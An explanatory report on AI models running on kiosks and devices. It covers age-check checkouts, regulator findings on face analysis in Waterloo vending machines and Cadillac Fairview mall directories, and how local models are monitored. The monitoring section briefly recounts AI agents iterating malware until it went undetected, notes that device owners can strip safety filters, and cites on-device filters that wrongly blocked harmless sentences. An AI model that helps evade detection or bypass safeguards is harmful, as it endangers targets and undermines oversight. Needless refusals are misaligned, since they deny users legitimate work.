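# AI models on kiosks and edge devices: review, updates and asset registries

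## What is an on-device model, and what changes when it leaves the data centre?

An on-device model is a trained AI model that runs on the device that uses its output. A self-checkout that estimates a shopper's age on its own computer has one, and so does a phone that transcribes speech without sending the recording anywhere. In the more familiar arrangement, the device sends its data over a network to a company's servers in a data centre ("the cloud"), which run the model and return an answer. Engineers also use the term "edge AI", which the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security defines as AI that makes its inferences and decisions on or near the device where the data originates, even if that device still relies on the cloud for updates and support.

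A model is stored as one or more files of numbers, called weights, which determine what it computes. A developer sets the weights by training the model on a large collection of examples, usually in a data centre. Inference means running the trained model on a new input to get an output. A single inference takes far less computing power than training, so a device that could not train a model may run it easily.

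In writing about AI, an edge device is one that processes data at or near its source. A kiosk is an unattended public machine, such as a vending machine, mall directory or self-checkout. "Edge device" also has a second meaning. *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued with the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, uses the term for equipment on the boundary of an organisation's network, such as routers and firewalls, whether or not it runs AI. The two categories overlap, since Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* lists "IoT edge devices", meaning internet-connected machines and sensors, among the equipment that a related CISA order covers.

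### The path of one input

The Lithuanian grocery chain Iki put a self-checkout with automatic age checks into one Vilnius store for a four-week trial, to test the technology before using it for sales. StrongPoint, the retail technology company that installed it, describes the process in enough detail to show how the machine handles a single face.

The sensor is a camera, which scans the shopper's face once the shopper consents. Software then prepares the picture for the model. This input processing typically means finding the face, cropping the image and resizing it to the dimensions the model expects. The Iki machine also checks whether the camera is seeing a live person or a photograph on a phone. The model estimates the shopper's age from the prepared image, and ordinary program code compares the estimate with a threshold, which was 25 in this trial. If the estimate is 25 or above, the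 checkout confirms the shopper's age automatically; otherwise an employee has to look. Finally, the device may send data onward. According to StrongPoint, the checkout in Vilnius sent nothing and deleted its data as soon as the result appeared on the screen, while a similar check in Estonia converts the face into a set of "points" and sends those to an algorithm in the cloud.

Other shops arrange the same steps differently. Biometric Update, a trade publication, describes a store where an age-estimation camera controls the door to the beer room. The door opens for customers who appear to be over 25, and staff get an app alert about the rest. The system logs all activity but stores no images. Scandit, which makes scanning software, runs the model on the shopper's phone instead of the kiosk, so "on-device" can mean the customer's device as well as the shop's. The checkout displays a QR code,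 the shopper takes a selfie in the phone's browser, and the phone estimates their age.

In an age check, the threshold matters as much as the model's weights. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests age-estimation algorithms, defines the false positive rate as the proportion of people of a given age below the threshold whom an algorithm estimates to be at or above it. Raising the threshold from 18 to 25 lets fewer 17-year-olds through and sends more 30-year-olds to the staff, without any change to the weights. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that the lowest false positive rate was 0.017 in the May 2026 results of NIST's "Challenge 25" test, which uses the 25-year threshold. Retailers can often choose the threshold themselves, so two shops with identical weights may run quite different age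 checks. Diebold Nixdorf's *Vynamic® Smart Vision* (2026), a product sheet for a self-checkout age check, advertises the adjustable threshold as a feature.

For that reason, identifying the model on a device means knowing its whole model package, not just its weights. The package is everything that must arrive together for the model to behave as intended. It includes the weights, the input processing, the thresholds and other settings, and any adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that specialise a base model for one task.

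Cryptographic hashes and signatures help to identify a package. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing the file changes the hash, so anyone who knows the expected hash can check whether a device holds the expected file. A hash alone does not show who produced the file, so the maker signs it with a secret key, and the device verifies the signature with the matching public key before it loads the model. Neither tool tests the model's quality, so a correctly signed model can still be inaccurate. A hash also covers only the file it was computed from, so a hash of the weights file stays the same when somebody edits a threshold in a separate settings file.

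### From microcontrollers to desktop computers

The smallest on-device models run on microcontrollers, the single-chip computers inside sensors and wearables. *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues, 2025) describes devices that often have only 32 to 512 kilobytes of working memory and draw milliwatts of power or less. Neural networks for these devices take up a few hundred kilobytes, partly because quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. Such models can recognise a gesture or monitor a heart trace.

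Cameras and vehicles run larger models. Jadhav (2026), in *Vsblty brings facial recognition to four-camera edge AI platform*, reports on a system that recognises faces and detects number plates without cloud processing. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a review of the security literature by Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), describes vehicle models that detect pedestrians, count passengers and spot road damage.

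Language models, the kind behind chatbots, now run on ordinary phones. One with 0.6 billion weights fits in 614 megabytes, according to *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building a small language model into a mobile app. Google (2026) reported that more than 140 million Android devices had access to its on-device model, Gemini Nano, in April. In June 2026 Apple announced two on-device models, with 3 billion and 20 billion weights. The larger model would take up too much of a device's working memory, so Apple stores it in slower flash storage and loads a selection of weights to suit each request, with 1 to 4 billion active at a time. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) ran some of the largest openly available language models on a desktop Mac with 512 gigabytes of memory.

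Most deployments are hybrids that combine on-device models with a connection to remote servers. Apple's announcement covered three further models that run on servers and handle heavier work such as complex reasoning and image generation. Even where all inference is local, the maker usually keeps a connection to send out new models and collect telemetry, the measurements a device reports about its own state and behaviour.

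### Maker, operator and site owner

Any public device involves three roles. The maker supplies the device and its model, the operator runs it day to day, and the site owner controls the premises where it stands. One company can fill all three roles, but a snack machine at the University of Waterloo in Canada had a different company in each role, and other companies were also involved.

The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Privacy Complaint PX24-00001* (2025) traces the supply chain for a university's vending machines. In October 2023 the university, as site owner, signed an agreement with the operator, Adaria Vending Services, which installed the machines that December and then stocked and maintained them. Adaria had bought or leased them from the confectionery company Mars. Mars had contracted with the maker, Invenda, whose software used a face-analysis library from another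 firm. The university had no contract with Mars or Invenda, and it understood that Adaria and Invenda had none with each other. Even the regulator had trouble establishing who supplied what. Based on information from the university, the first version of its report named the wrong company as the source of the face-detection software, and the Commissioner had to issue a revised version after that company objected.

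This is not unique to vending machines. Intel's *German Grocery Store Improves Self-Checkout Experience with AI* describes a supermarket in Freiburg, Germany, where the retailer, EDEKA Beckesepp, uses a self-checkout terminal and software from Diebold Nixdorf and a processor from Intel. The age-estimation technology comes from a fourth company, Yoti, according to Biometric Update. A shopper who wanted to know why the machine had refused a sale would probably ask the cashier first, and the cashier would have to go through several companies to reach anyone able to answer.

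### Why companies put models on devices

Speed is usually the main argument for running a model on the device, since the data does not have to travel to a server and back. The computing itself is slower on a small device, though. *Adaptive AI Task Partitioning and Safe Offloading in Heterogeneous Edge-Cloud Continuum* (2026) timed image-recognition networks on an edge device and on a cloud server, excluding network time. MobileNetV2, which was designed for small devices, took 71.9 milliseconds per image on the edge device and 4.18 on the server. The much heavier VGG16 took 667 milliseconds on the edge device and 1.16 on the server. Local inference is quicker overall only when the network trip takes longer than about 68 milliseconds for MobileNetV2 or 666 for VGG16, and a good connection can be faster than either. The stronger argument is that the delay on a device does not depend on the connection,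 because the worst delay matters more than the average when a car must brake for a pedestrian.

On-device models are also useful because they can run without a network connection. StrongPoint believes its Vilnius checkout could in theory work without internet access. In its *TechSonar reports* (2024), the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy authority for EU institutions, gives the starker example of military drones whose radio link an enemy has jammed.

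The evidence on cost is more mixed. *Less Is More* gives OpenAI's April 2026 prices for flagship cloud models as $4.50 to $30 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and puts the cost of an on-device query at zero. That is correct for the usage fee, but the device's owner now pays for the hardware and electricity. Local queries also used more energy in the desktop Mac experiment, at 5.9 to 10.3 watt-hours each against roughly 1.6 in the cloud. The cloud figure is an estimate from the literature, not a measurement, but a gap is likely because a data-centre chip serves many users at once, while the Mac served one at a time. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, ran identical models on both kinds of hardware, one query at a time, and still found that cloud chips delivered at least 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as local chips.

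Their study still offers the best case for moving work off servers. Small models that fit on local machines could handle 88.7% of a million single-turn chat and reasoning queries if each query went to the local model that handled it best. The strongest single model averaged 71.4%. In simulation, sending easy queries to local models and hard ones to the cloud cut energy, computing and cost by 60 to 80% compared with using the cloud for everything. The savings come from using small models for the queries they can handle, and they favour hybrid systems over devices working alone.

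Privacy is the benefit that makers advertise most. If a phone analyses its owner's heart rate or messages by itself, no copy needs to travel to a server where the provider could reuse it or a thief could steal it. The EDPS accepts that this fits well with the legal principles of confidentiality and data minimisation (processing no more personal data than a purpose requires). *Less Is More* overstates the benefit when it calls the privacy of local inference "not a policy promise" but "an architectural fact". The architecture determines where the model runs, but other software on the same device can still transmit the results. The EDPS warns that a device can build a profile of its user locally and then pass it to data brokers.

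### Five differences from the cloud

The table compares a typical cloud service with a typical on-device model. A hybrid can fall anywhere between the two columns.

| | Model in a data centre | Model on a device |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | The provider can record every request | The device keeps or sends only what its maker programmed it to |
| Versions in use | Few, and the provider can list them | Many, depending on hardware and update history |
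| Withdrawal | The provider switches the model off for everyone | Each device must receive and apply the change |
| Physical access | Data-centre staff | Owners, repairers and, at a kiosk, the public |
| Personal data | Travels to the provider | Can stay on the device, though results may leave |

Logging is the clearest example of how the advantages and drawbacks come from the same source. StrongPoint promotes its Vilnius checkout as leaving no digital footprint, which is a real gain for the shopper. It also means that if such a machine wrongly approved a 16-year-old, nobody could find out later what age it had estimated. The beer-room system takes a middle course by logging its activity without keeping faces.

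Several versions run at once partly because hardware differs. The software agency NineTwoThree (2026) reports that Gemini Nano 4, the newest generation of Google's phone model, needs at least 12 gigabytes of memory and a high-end processor. Many phones will therefore stay on older generations. When Android Authority compared Nano 3 with the "Fast" variant of Nano 4 in August 2026, the newer model was more accurate and much wordier. Apps on these phones use the version of the model that the phone's system software provides, so the same app can give different answers on two phones.

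A faulty model is harder to withdraw from devices than from a data centre. A checkout that can work offline will keep running the faulty model during a network failure. Even if the maker has a corrected version ready within an hour, it may have to wait for the last machine to reconnect, or send a technician.

Physical access changes who the likely attacker is. Tsiatsikas and colleagues observe that local inference reduces exposure to network attacks and narrows the target to the device itself. That would be reassuring for a server behind locked doors, but a vending machine stands in a corridor all night, and a phone's owner has physical possession of the model's weights.

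The privacy case for on-device models is strongest for a phone, where the person whose data the model processes also owns the device. A kiosk belongs to a company but processes the faces of passers-by. Diebold Nixdorf promises in its product sheet to delete images immediately, but does not state there whether the model runs in the terminal or on a server. At the University of Waterloo, Invenda's software detected faces, estimated age and gender, and uploaded records of these events to Invenda's cloud service. The university told the Commissioner that it had not known about the face detection.

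## What did regulators find when they examined face analysis in public kiosks?

The University of Waterloo found out about the face detection in its snack machines because the software on one of them failed. In February 2024, a machine in the Modern Languages building displayed an error message naming the program "Invenda.Vending.FacialRecognition.App.exe". Lucas Di Pietro, an engineering student, noticed the message, according to the university's *Meet the students who broke the vending machine story*. After students posted about it on social media, the university said it had been unaware of the technology and asked to have it disabled, according to Global News' *Ontario university to remove vending machines due to facial recognition technology concerns*. All 29 machines were removed from campus in March.

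Ontario's privacy commissioner investigated mainly by reviewing documents. Three other Canadian commissioners had already examined similar software in the touchscreen maps at Cadillac Fairview's shopping malls. Their staff copied data from one of the devices and from a supplier's server, and found much more than the company had told them about.

### What the vending machines did

Each Waterloo machine had an optical sensor that fed continuous video to a computer inside the machine. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario used technical manuals supplied by the university to work out how the computer processed the video. Two processes ran on every frame. The first looked for a face, captured an image of it, extracted its features and estimated the person's age and gender. According to the manuals, the software estimated these by comparing the features with hundreds of thousands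 of faces in a software library. These were probably the faces on which the supplier trained the model, since a trained model does not normally need its training pictures to make an estimate.

The second process counted people by comparing those in the current frame with those in the previous frame and adding one to the total for each new person it could not match. A student who stood in front of the machine choosing a snack counted once, but one who walked away and came back would presumably have counted twice.

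The university reported that the software estimated the buyer's age and gender in at most 80% of sales, with an "accuracy confidence level" of 60 to 80%, and recorded the rest as "unknown". If that level means the share of estimates that were correct, the software was right about at most 48 to 64% of buyers.

According to the manuals, the machine uploaded only four items from this analysis to Invenda's cloud service at each sale: the time, the estimated age, the estimated gender and the number of people. The university's list was longer and included the product sold, a map of where customers had touched the screen, and records of people who walked past. A separate payment record went to the same cloud service with the time, the amount and whether the payment had succeeded. The university maintained that nobody could match the payment records to the others, although both carried timestamps.

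### Whether a few milliseconds count as collection

The companies in the supply chain denied that the machines collected personal information. Soon after the story broke, Adaria, the operator, said that the machines used motion sensors to detect a nearby customer and did not store or process biometric data, according to *Ontario university removes vending machines with FRT installed* (2024), a news item from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A director of Adaria later certified that the company held no images of faces or other biometric information from the machines. Mars wrote that the machines could not "capture, retain or transmit imagery". Invenda, the maker, gave the most specific assurance, warranting that its software "operates entirely locally" and processes images in real time without saving them to permanent storage or sending them over the internet.

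The Ontario Commissioner found no evidence that any of the vendors kept or further used personal information beyond the first temporary capture, so Invenda may well have been right about what happened to the images after processing. The disagreement was about the capture itself. The manuals contained a sample input image that clearly showed a person's face, which is hard to reconcile with Mars's letter.

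The university argued that the sensor's resolution was too low to produce an identifiable image, or even for the sensor to count as a camera. John Gayle, the Commissioner's investigator, cited forensic research suggesting that 20 pixels across a face can be enough to identify an unknown person, and noted that the lower-resolution sensors had 640. Those 640 pixels span the whole picture, and the face fills only part of it, but this hardly affects the conclusion because a face has to fill only about 3% of the picture's width to reach 20 pixels, and a customer stands close to the machine.

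The university also argued that an image deleted within milliseconds was not "recorded information", which is how Ontario's public-sector privacy law usually defines personal information. But the law's rules on collection expressly cover unrecorded information too. Gayle also rejected the description of the processing as entirely real-time, because the software had to keep a face in memory long enough to analyse it and keep earlier frames to compare with later ones.

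Once the images counted as collected, the university had little legal justification for collecting them. A public institution in Ontario may collect personal information only if a statute expressly authorises it, if the purpose is law enforcement, or if the information is necessary for a lawful activity. Demographic data might help a vendor choose its stock, but it is not necessary for selling snacks. The Commissioner had earlier accepted video recording of students during online exams because supervising the exams required it. The university had also given no notice, so people could not choose to avoid the machines.

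This reasoning also applies to devices other than vending machines. A model that estimates age from a camera image has to hold that image in memory, so running it on the device does not by itself avoid collecting personal information. Deleting the image immediately reduces what a thief could steal or a company could reuse, but the company still needs legal authority and has to give notice.

The Commissioner published its findings on 11 June 2025, according to Imprint's *Information watchdog addresses UW responsibility in vending machine privacy violations* (2025), and reissued them on 27 August because the university had named the wrong software supplier. The correction changed some technical details but none of the findings. That is reasonable because the conclusion about collection depended on the software needing an image of a face, which any supplier's version would have needed.

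The mistake shows how heavily the investigation relied on the university's answers. Gayle treated it as further evidence that the university did not understand what it had bought, but his office had published the wrong name too. The evidence consisted of the manuals, the companies' letters, Adaria's certificate, the purchasing documents and the university's written answers. The Ontario Commissioner does not describe examining a machine or Invenda's cloud records. The machines had left the campus by March 2024, and Invenda had assured the university that it had permanently deleted the data. Finding no evidence that anyone kept personal information therefore means less than it would if investigators had searched a machine.

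### Why the university did not know

The university had several chances to find the camera during the purchasing process. In June 2023 it invited bids from snack vending companies and asked for a picture and the specifications of each machine, its data and network requirements, and the roles of any subcontractors. Adaria replied that it would use no subcontractors, although the machines came from Mars and ran Invenda's software. In its bid, Adaria described its own system for tracking sales but did not mention face detection. It did say that it was working with Mars to introduce new "intelligent" machines, and it included a brochure stating that they needed "High Traffic/Dwell Time", meaning many people passing or lingering nearby.

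The Ontario Commissioner considered the contract sound. It gave the university ownership of any personal information, required Adaria and its subcontractors to obey privacy law, and allowed the university to commission a security audit. These clauses did not help, because nobody at the university knew there was any face data to protect.

The university also had a procedure for checking new technology, the Information Risk Assessment. Its questionnaire covers biometrics and "technology with surveillance capabilities". Staff skipped the assessment because they believed the machines would handle only payment data. The procedure had a gap, since buyers who do not know that a machine has a camera have no obvious reason to start the assessment in which they would be asked about it. Gayle concluded that the description of the new machines should have prompted the assessment, which would probably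 have exposed the risk.

privacylawyer.ca's *Ontario privacy finding* (2025), a commentary on a Canadian privacy law blog, argues that this judgment relies on hindsight. The university had not asked for face detection, its contract did not mention it, and its direct supplier apparently did not know about it either. Few people in 2023 would have thought to ask whether a snack machine used biometrics. Expecting universities and hospitals to take apart everything they buy, the commentary argues, would be a heavy burden. It also suggests that the university might have escaped responsibility altogether by renting out floor space, because Adaria would then not have been its service provider.

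The objection is strongest where it concerns Adaria. The Commissioner also inferred that Adaria did not know about the collection, so Adaria might have answered a questionnaire incorrectly, and an asset registry compiled from its paperwork would have contained the same error. But finding the feature probably did not require dismantling a machine. The Commissioner cites an Invenda brochure for the age and gender estimates, which suggests that the maker was willing to advertise them. Somebody had to ask Invenda, and neither the university nor Adaria had a contract with it. Under changes to Ontario's law that took effect in July 2025, public institutions must conduct a privacy impact assessment in similar circumstances.

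### How investigators found the mall data

People also learned of Cadillac Fairview's software from a screen. In July 2018 somebody posted a photograph on Reddit of a directory at the Chinook Centre in Calgary that was displaying code with the words "FaceEncoder" and "FaceAnalyzer". The directories had cameras behind their protective glass, where visitors would not easily notice them. Mappedin, the company that supplied the directory software, had installed face analysis for Cadillac Fairview, which wanted to count visitors and estimate their ages and genders. The face analysis ran in 12 malls, on roughly 60% of the directories, from the end of May until the end of July.

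The Privacy Commissioners of Canada, Alberta and British Columbia give the fullest account of what happened next in their *Joint investigation of The Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (2020). Cadillac Fairview told the commissioners that all processing took place locally and in real time, and that it kept only anonymous estimates of age and gender. Invenda later made much the same claims to Adaria.

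The investigators visited the company's headquarters in Toronto, where they watched a directory in operation and copied records from it for forensic analysis. The records showed that the software included FaceNet, a program designed to recognise faces. They also showed that, for each face it detected, the directory sent Mappedin not just an age and a gender but also the time, the mall, identifiers for the directory and camera, a random number to distinguish the faces in view, and a numerical representation of the face.

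Engineers call such a representation an embedding. FaceNet converts a picture of a face into a list of 128 numbers. Two pictures of the same person should produce lists that are closer together than those of two different people. A program can use the distances to identify somebody, by comparing a new face with a database of named ones, or to keep track of which face is which in front of a screen. The commissioners found no evidence that Cadillac Fairview or Mappedin had tried to identify anyone.

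After the first site visit, Cadillac Fairview submitted a report it had commissioned from a professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. The professor concluded that the software reported no personal information and that the stored estimates were anonymous. He worked only from parts of the program code and three items of correspondence about the investigation, all supplied by the company's lawyers, and did not have the stored data. His report also mentioned FaceNet, contradicting the company's claim that the software had no facial recognition capabilities.

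The investigators then went to Mappedin's headquarters and obtained a copy of the database where the directories had sent their records. It was on a decommissioned server and contained 5,061,324 face representations. Some had timestamps as late as 3 August, although Cadillac Fairview said it had stopped using the software on 31 July. Mappedin could not explain why it had collected the representations, because the person responsible for the code had left the company. Cadillac Fairview said it had not known the database existed, according to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Cadillac Fairview Collected 5 Million Shoppers’ Images* (2020).

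The title of that news release is misleading because one shopper could produce several records, and the commissioners did not know how many people the five million records represented. The software had also deleted the images themselves. The main exception was 16 one-hour videos that the cameras recorded at two Ontario malls while the company was calibrating the system. Cadillac Fairview told the investigators about the calibration, and they found that three of the videos also had sound.

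The Privacy Commissioners of Canada, Alberta and British Columbia reached the same conclusion about brief capture that Ontario's commissioner later adopted. They also classed the stored embeddings as sensitive biometric information. They reasoned that an age estimate would not identify anyone by itself, but might when combined with an embedding, a place and a time. The commissioners did not accept that decommissioning the server was equivalent to deleting the data, because anyone with the server could easily switch it back on.

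Cadillac Fairview argued that its privacy policy gave it whatever consent it needed. The relevant passage was about 2,300 words into the 5,000-word policy, and the stickers on the mall doors listed "safety and security" as the only purpose of video recording. The commissioners concluded that the company should have asked visitors to opt in at the directory. Cadillac Fairview disputed the findings but deleted the data it did not need for legal purposes. It refused to promise to ask people to opt in if it ever used the software again.

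### The case for the mall owner

Two shoppers, Joshua Cleaver and Curtis Kieres, asked permission to bring a class action on behalf of everyone who had used the directories. The Supreme Court of British Columbia refused in *Cleaver v. The Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (2025). At this stage the claimants must show "some basis in fact" for the issues that class members supposedly share, but the judge does not decide who is right.

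The claimants had relied on the commissioners' findings, but Justice Forth accepted these as background, not as proof that they were true. That weakened the evidence of the claimants' software expert, Jason Frankovitz, who had drawn largely on those findings for his first report and had not examined the software for it. Their privacy expert was not qualified to explain how the software worked. That left the judge with the evidence of Richard Zhang, a computer scientist retained by Cadillac Fairview, who had examined the stored data.

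Zhang said the software was meant to analyse faces, not recognise them. He said an embedding is not unique to one person and nobody can turn it back into the original picture. To test whether the two claimants could find themselves in the database, he converted 35 photographs of them into embeddings and looked for the closest stored record to each, but every match was wrong. None of the 15 closest records for Cleaver came from British Columbia, where he had used the directories. The closest ones for Kieres dated from 13 and 21 July, but he had been in Calgary from 9 to 12 July.

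Frankovitz then filtered the records by place, date, gender and age. This left 1,503 records for men aged 38 to 53 at the Chinook Centre during Kieres's visit, and he suggested narrowing them further by hour and directory. Zhang replied that even if only one record remained, nobody could reliably confirm that it was Kieres's. The judge accepted Zhang's view, found the data anonymous, and held that there was no basis in fact for the claim that the cameras had recorded facial images.

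Zhang tested the actual records, so his experiment is better evidence about identification than the commissioners' reasoning from what FaceNet was designed to do. But nobody had established that either man's face was in the database, and a search for someone who is not in it can produce only false matches. The experiment therefore shows that the closest record can easily belong to a stranger, but not how often the software would correctly find someone whose face it had stored.

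The judge's finding about recorded images is harder to reconcile with the other evidence. Zhang described software that took an image of a face and converted it into numbers. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, who reviewed the judgment during the Waterloo case, concluded that by "recorded" the judge must have meant "permanently recorded". Even that reading does not account for the 16 calibration videos. The commissioners had examined these videos, but the claimants could not prove they existed by citing the commissioners' report.

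The British Columbia Court of Appeal upheld the refusal in August 2026. Mach (2026), in *BCCA*, reports that the claimants had not challenged the finding that a class action was unsuitable for the dispute, which was enough to defeat the appeal. The court also saw no apparent damage from the company's conduct. Katherine Booth, of the law firm Bennett Jones, reads the decision as clarifying how much evidence claimants must produce at this stage. Neither court held a trial on whether the directories had broken privacy law.

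### What the paperwork could and could not establish

| | Waterloo vending machines | Cadillac Fairview directories |
|---|---|---|
| Company's assurance | Processing was entirely local, with no images stored or sent | Processing was local, and only anonymous age and gender estimates remained |
| Main evidence | Manuals, letters, a certificate and purchasing documents | Company statements, an expert report, records from a directory and the supplier's database |
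| Images held briefly in memory | Yes | Yes |
| Data found after processing | No evidence of retained personal information | 5,061,324 face representations, plus 16 calibration videos |
| Evidence that anyone used the data to identify people | None | None |

At Waterloo, the manuals showed that the machines captured faces, because they had to explain how the product worked. The purchasing documents showed what the university had failed to ask. Documents were much less useful for showing what the companies had kept, because Adaria could certify only what was in its own possession or control, and Invenda's warranty described what its software was supposed to do.

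In the mall case, the contract between Cadillac Fairview and Mappedin mentioned webcams but not face analysis. Cadillac Fairview's assurance about what it kept was wrong, though its staff could have signed it in good faith if the company really did not know about the database. The investigators discovered the error only because they copied records from a directory kiosk and traced them to Mappedin, and because Mappedin had not deleted the data.

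Testing Invenda's warranty in the same way would have required a working machine, a record of what it transmitted and access to the cloud service. Attestation, in which a device provides signed evidence of its loaded software, might have revealed the face-detection program before it crashed, but it would not have shown what Invenda kept in the cloud.

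## Who can see what a model does once it runs on the device?

The investigators at Waterloo and the malls looked for personal data the devices had collected. Anyone responsible for an on-device model also needs to know whether it still gives correct answers and what people use it for. A cloud provider can check its own records for this. A device's maker sees only what the device sends back, and the operator and site owner often see less.

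### What a cloud provider can see

A company that runs a language model on its own servers receives every prompt (the text or file a user submits) and produces every answer, and it can link both to an account. Software can search this traffic for illegal images or forbidden requests. Staff can read the flagged conversations, look for other accounts that behave the same way, and close them as a group.

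Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The total includes people banned for using Claude from countries Anthropic does not serve, so it is not a count of dangerous users. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the same period, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans. It also sent 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material. Most of these came from comparing uploaded files with the hashes of known images, and another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new images, both of which require access to the file.

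Some misuse becomes clear only when the provider looks at many requests together. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking spy whose AI agents kept checking whether security products detected his malware, and rebuilt it until it went undetected. A single request to modify a program would have revealed little, but Anthropic could identify more than 20 target organisations from the operation as a whole. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence campaign whose operators had ChatGPT polish their internal work reports, which disclosed how they tried to avoid detection.

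Cloud providers still miss a good deal of misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that malicious groups may use several models and platforms, so each company sees only part of an operation. Groups with enough accounts can also evade bans easily. Anthropic found one reseller network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and replacing each one it lost. In another case, an attacker used a stolen access key for about three weeks.

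### What disappears with local inference

When the model runs on the device, the provider no longer receives prompts and answers by default. It cannot compare users, and it may have no account to close. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting AI models while they are in use. Commercial cloud providers already had the underlying technology for fifteen of them in production, although it might not withstand a determined adversary. Ansari warns that the methods that depend on a provider's platform become less effective when people run models on their own hardware.

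Kiosks usually have no user accounts, so the main loss from running a model on the device instead of in the cloud is the chance to check its answers. Gascón and Raykova (2026), who both work at Google, describe this problem there in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*. Developers can know that a model is running on millions of phones without knowing whether a translation model struggles with new slang, or whether an image classifier does worse in a particular region's lighting. A cloud provider would not automatically know either, but it could have people check the answers to a sample of requests.

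In the developer forum thread *"FoundationModels GenerationError error 2" on iOS 26 beta 3*, somebody reported that Apple's on-device safety filter had blocked a harmless sentence about the television series *Murderbot*. An Apple engineer suggested rewording the prompt or, if it contained nothing sensitive, filing a feedback report with the details attached. A cloud provider could have searched its logs for similar mistakes, but Apple had to rely on developers to report them.

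Owning a device does not necessarily let someone see more of what a model does on it. According to TrendAI's *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime*, Google Chrome installs a 4.27-gigabyte model on suitable desktop computers without asking. Any website with an ordinary secure connection can then run the model, and Chrome shows neither a consent request nor a sign that the model is in use.

### Logs that wait for a connection

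A log on the device is the most direct substitute for a provider's records. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends recording the number of inferences, the model's confidence, the time each inference takes, and any decisions or actions that follow. A device that is often offline can store these entries and forward them when it reconnects. The Centre also advises specialists to have devices sign their logs so that later changes to entries can be detected. Signing protects less against someone who controls the device and its signing key, because that person can sign false entries.

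For an age check, a useful log entry would contain the time, the estimated age, the threshold, the version of the model package and whether an employee stepped in. Unlike the Vilnius checkout, a machine that kept such entries would let the retailer look up a wrong estimate later. But without the picture, the retailer could not rerun the model to learn why the estimate was wrong.

*SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) applies a similar idea to small language models. Its system records each safety decision with the rule behind it, the evidence consulted and the outcome. It logs approvals as well as refusals, which matters because any harmful answer that reaches the user is one the system approved.

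Devices with little storage may have to choose which cases to keep. In *Online Continual Learning in Edge-Cloud Applications* (2026), a vehicle keeps only questionable cases, such as those where the driver's action differs from the model's prediction. It raises an alarm to start retraining when it detects a change and has cases waiting, when its storage is full, or when cases have waited too long. This saves space and collects many useful errors, but it misses any mistake that the driver and the model both make.

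### Small models that check the main model

A device can also do some of the provider's screening itself. A guardrail model is a separate classifier that checks a prompt before it reaches the main model, or an answer before it reaches the user. Apple's developer tools include such filters, according to WWDC Notes, a collection of notes on the company's developer conference. The filters screen instructions, prompts and requests to use other software, then screen the output for anything harmful that got through.

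These classifiers can be small. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents one that is 23 to 90 times smaller than competing models. On prompts, its F1 score was within 1.7 points of the best competing model's. The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 here and is high only if a classifier catches most harmful texts and most of the texts it flags are harmful. Because the classifier is small and does all its checks in one pass, a device doesn't need to run a second large model to supervise the first.

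How the checks fit together also affects their accuracy. Zhou and colleagues' system decides whether to accept a request, how to handle it, whether it has found documents to support an answer, and whether to release the answer. When the researchers withheld the documents from the final check, the share of correct release decisions fell from 96.0% to 69.5%, although every component was still in place. One debatable design choice is that a request matching a list of harmless patterns goes straight through, even if the attack detector would have flagged it. This reduces needless refusals but gives attackers a pattern to imitate.

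Agents, which carry out tasks by operating apps, are harder to check because the relevant evidence may lie many steps back. Suppose a user tells a phone agent to spend no more than $50, and the agent reaches the payment screen thirty steps later. A small guardrail model can read only a short stretch of text at once, so the spending limit may no longer be in the text it reads. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) addresses this with a running record of only the facts that later safety decisions depend on. It also trains the guardrail model to distinguish the action that breaks the user's instructions from earlier actions that already justify stopping the agent.

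Some companies use on-device classifiers to watch the user's data instead of the model. Villamil (2026) reports in *On-device AI security moves below the OS in AI PCs* that the security company CrowdStrike has a model for protecting sensitive data that runs on an Intel chip in Dell computers. It is meant to stop employees from pasting confidential material into chatbots, and it inspects the material on the device so that it doesn't have to be sent to another server. The article comes from a paid media partner of the event where the companies presented the product, and it gives no error rates.

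The maker of a local filter can't easily see its mistakes, such as the one with the *Murderbot* sentence. In *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, another developer reported the same problem with a sporting name on iOS 27, one yearly release later. The person who controls the device may also be able to remove the filter. Ansari concludes that further training can remove safeguards inside a model, while controls outside it may survive. A phone's operating system can enforce a filter on the apps that use its built-in model, but someone who downloads weights to a desktop computer can leave the filter out.

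### Detecting errors without the right answers

A model can become less accurate when the world around it changes, even if its weights stay the same. Engineers call this drift. *Performance Drift Detection in Machine Learning as a Service* (Kanneganti, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that recognises a patient's movements from a wearable sensor. If the patients are older than before, or wear the sensor on the ankle instead of the wrist, accuracy might fall from 93% to 68%. These figures are illustrative, not measurements.

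Measuring a model's accuracy requires the correct answers, which a device seldom has. A vending machine that estimates customers' ages, for example, has no record of their real ages. Makers therefore look for indirect signs of accuracy, mainly in the model's confidence and the statistics of its inputs.

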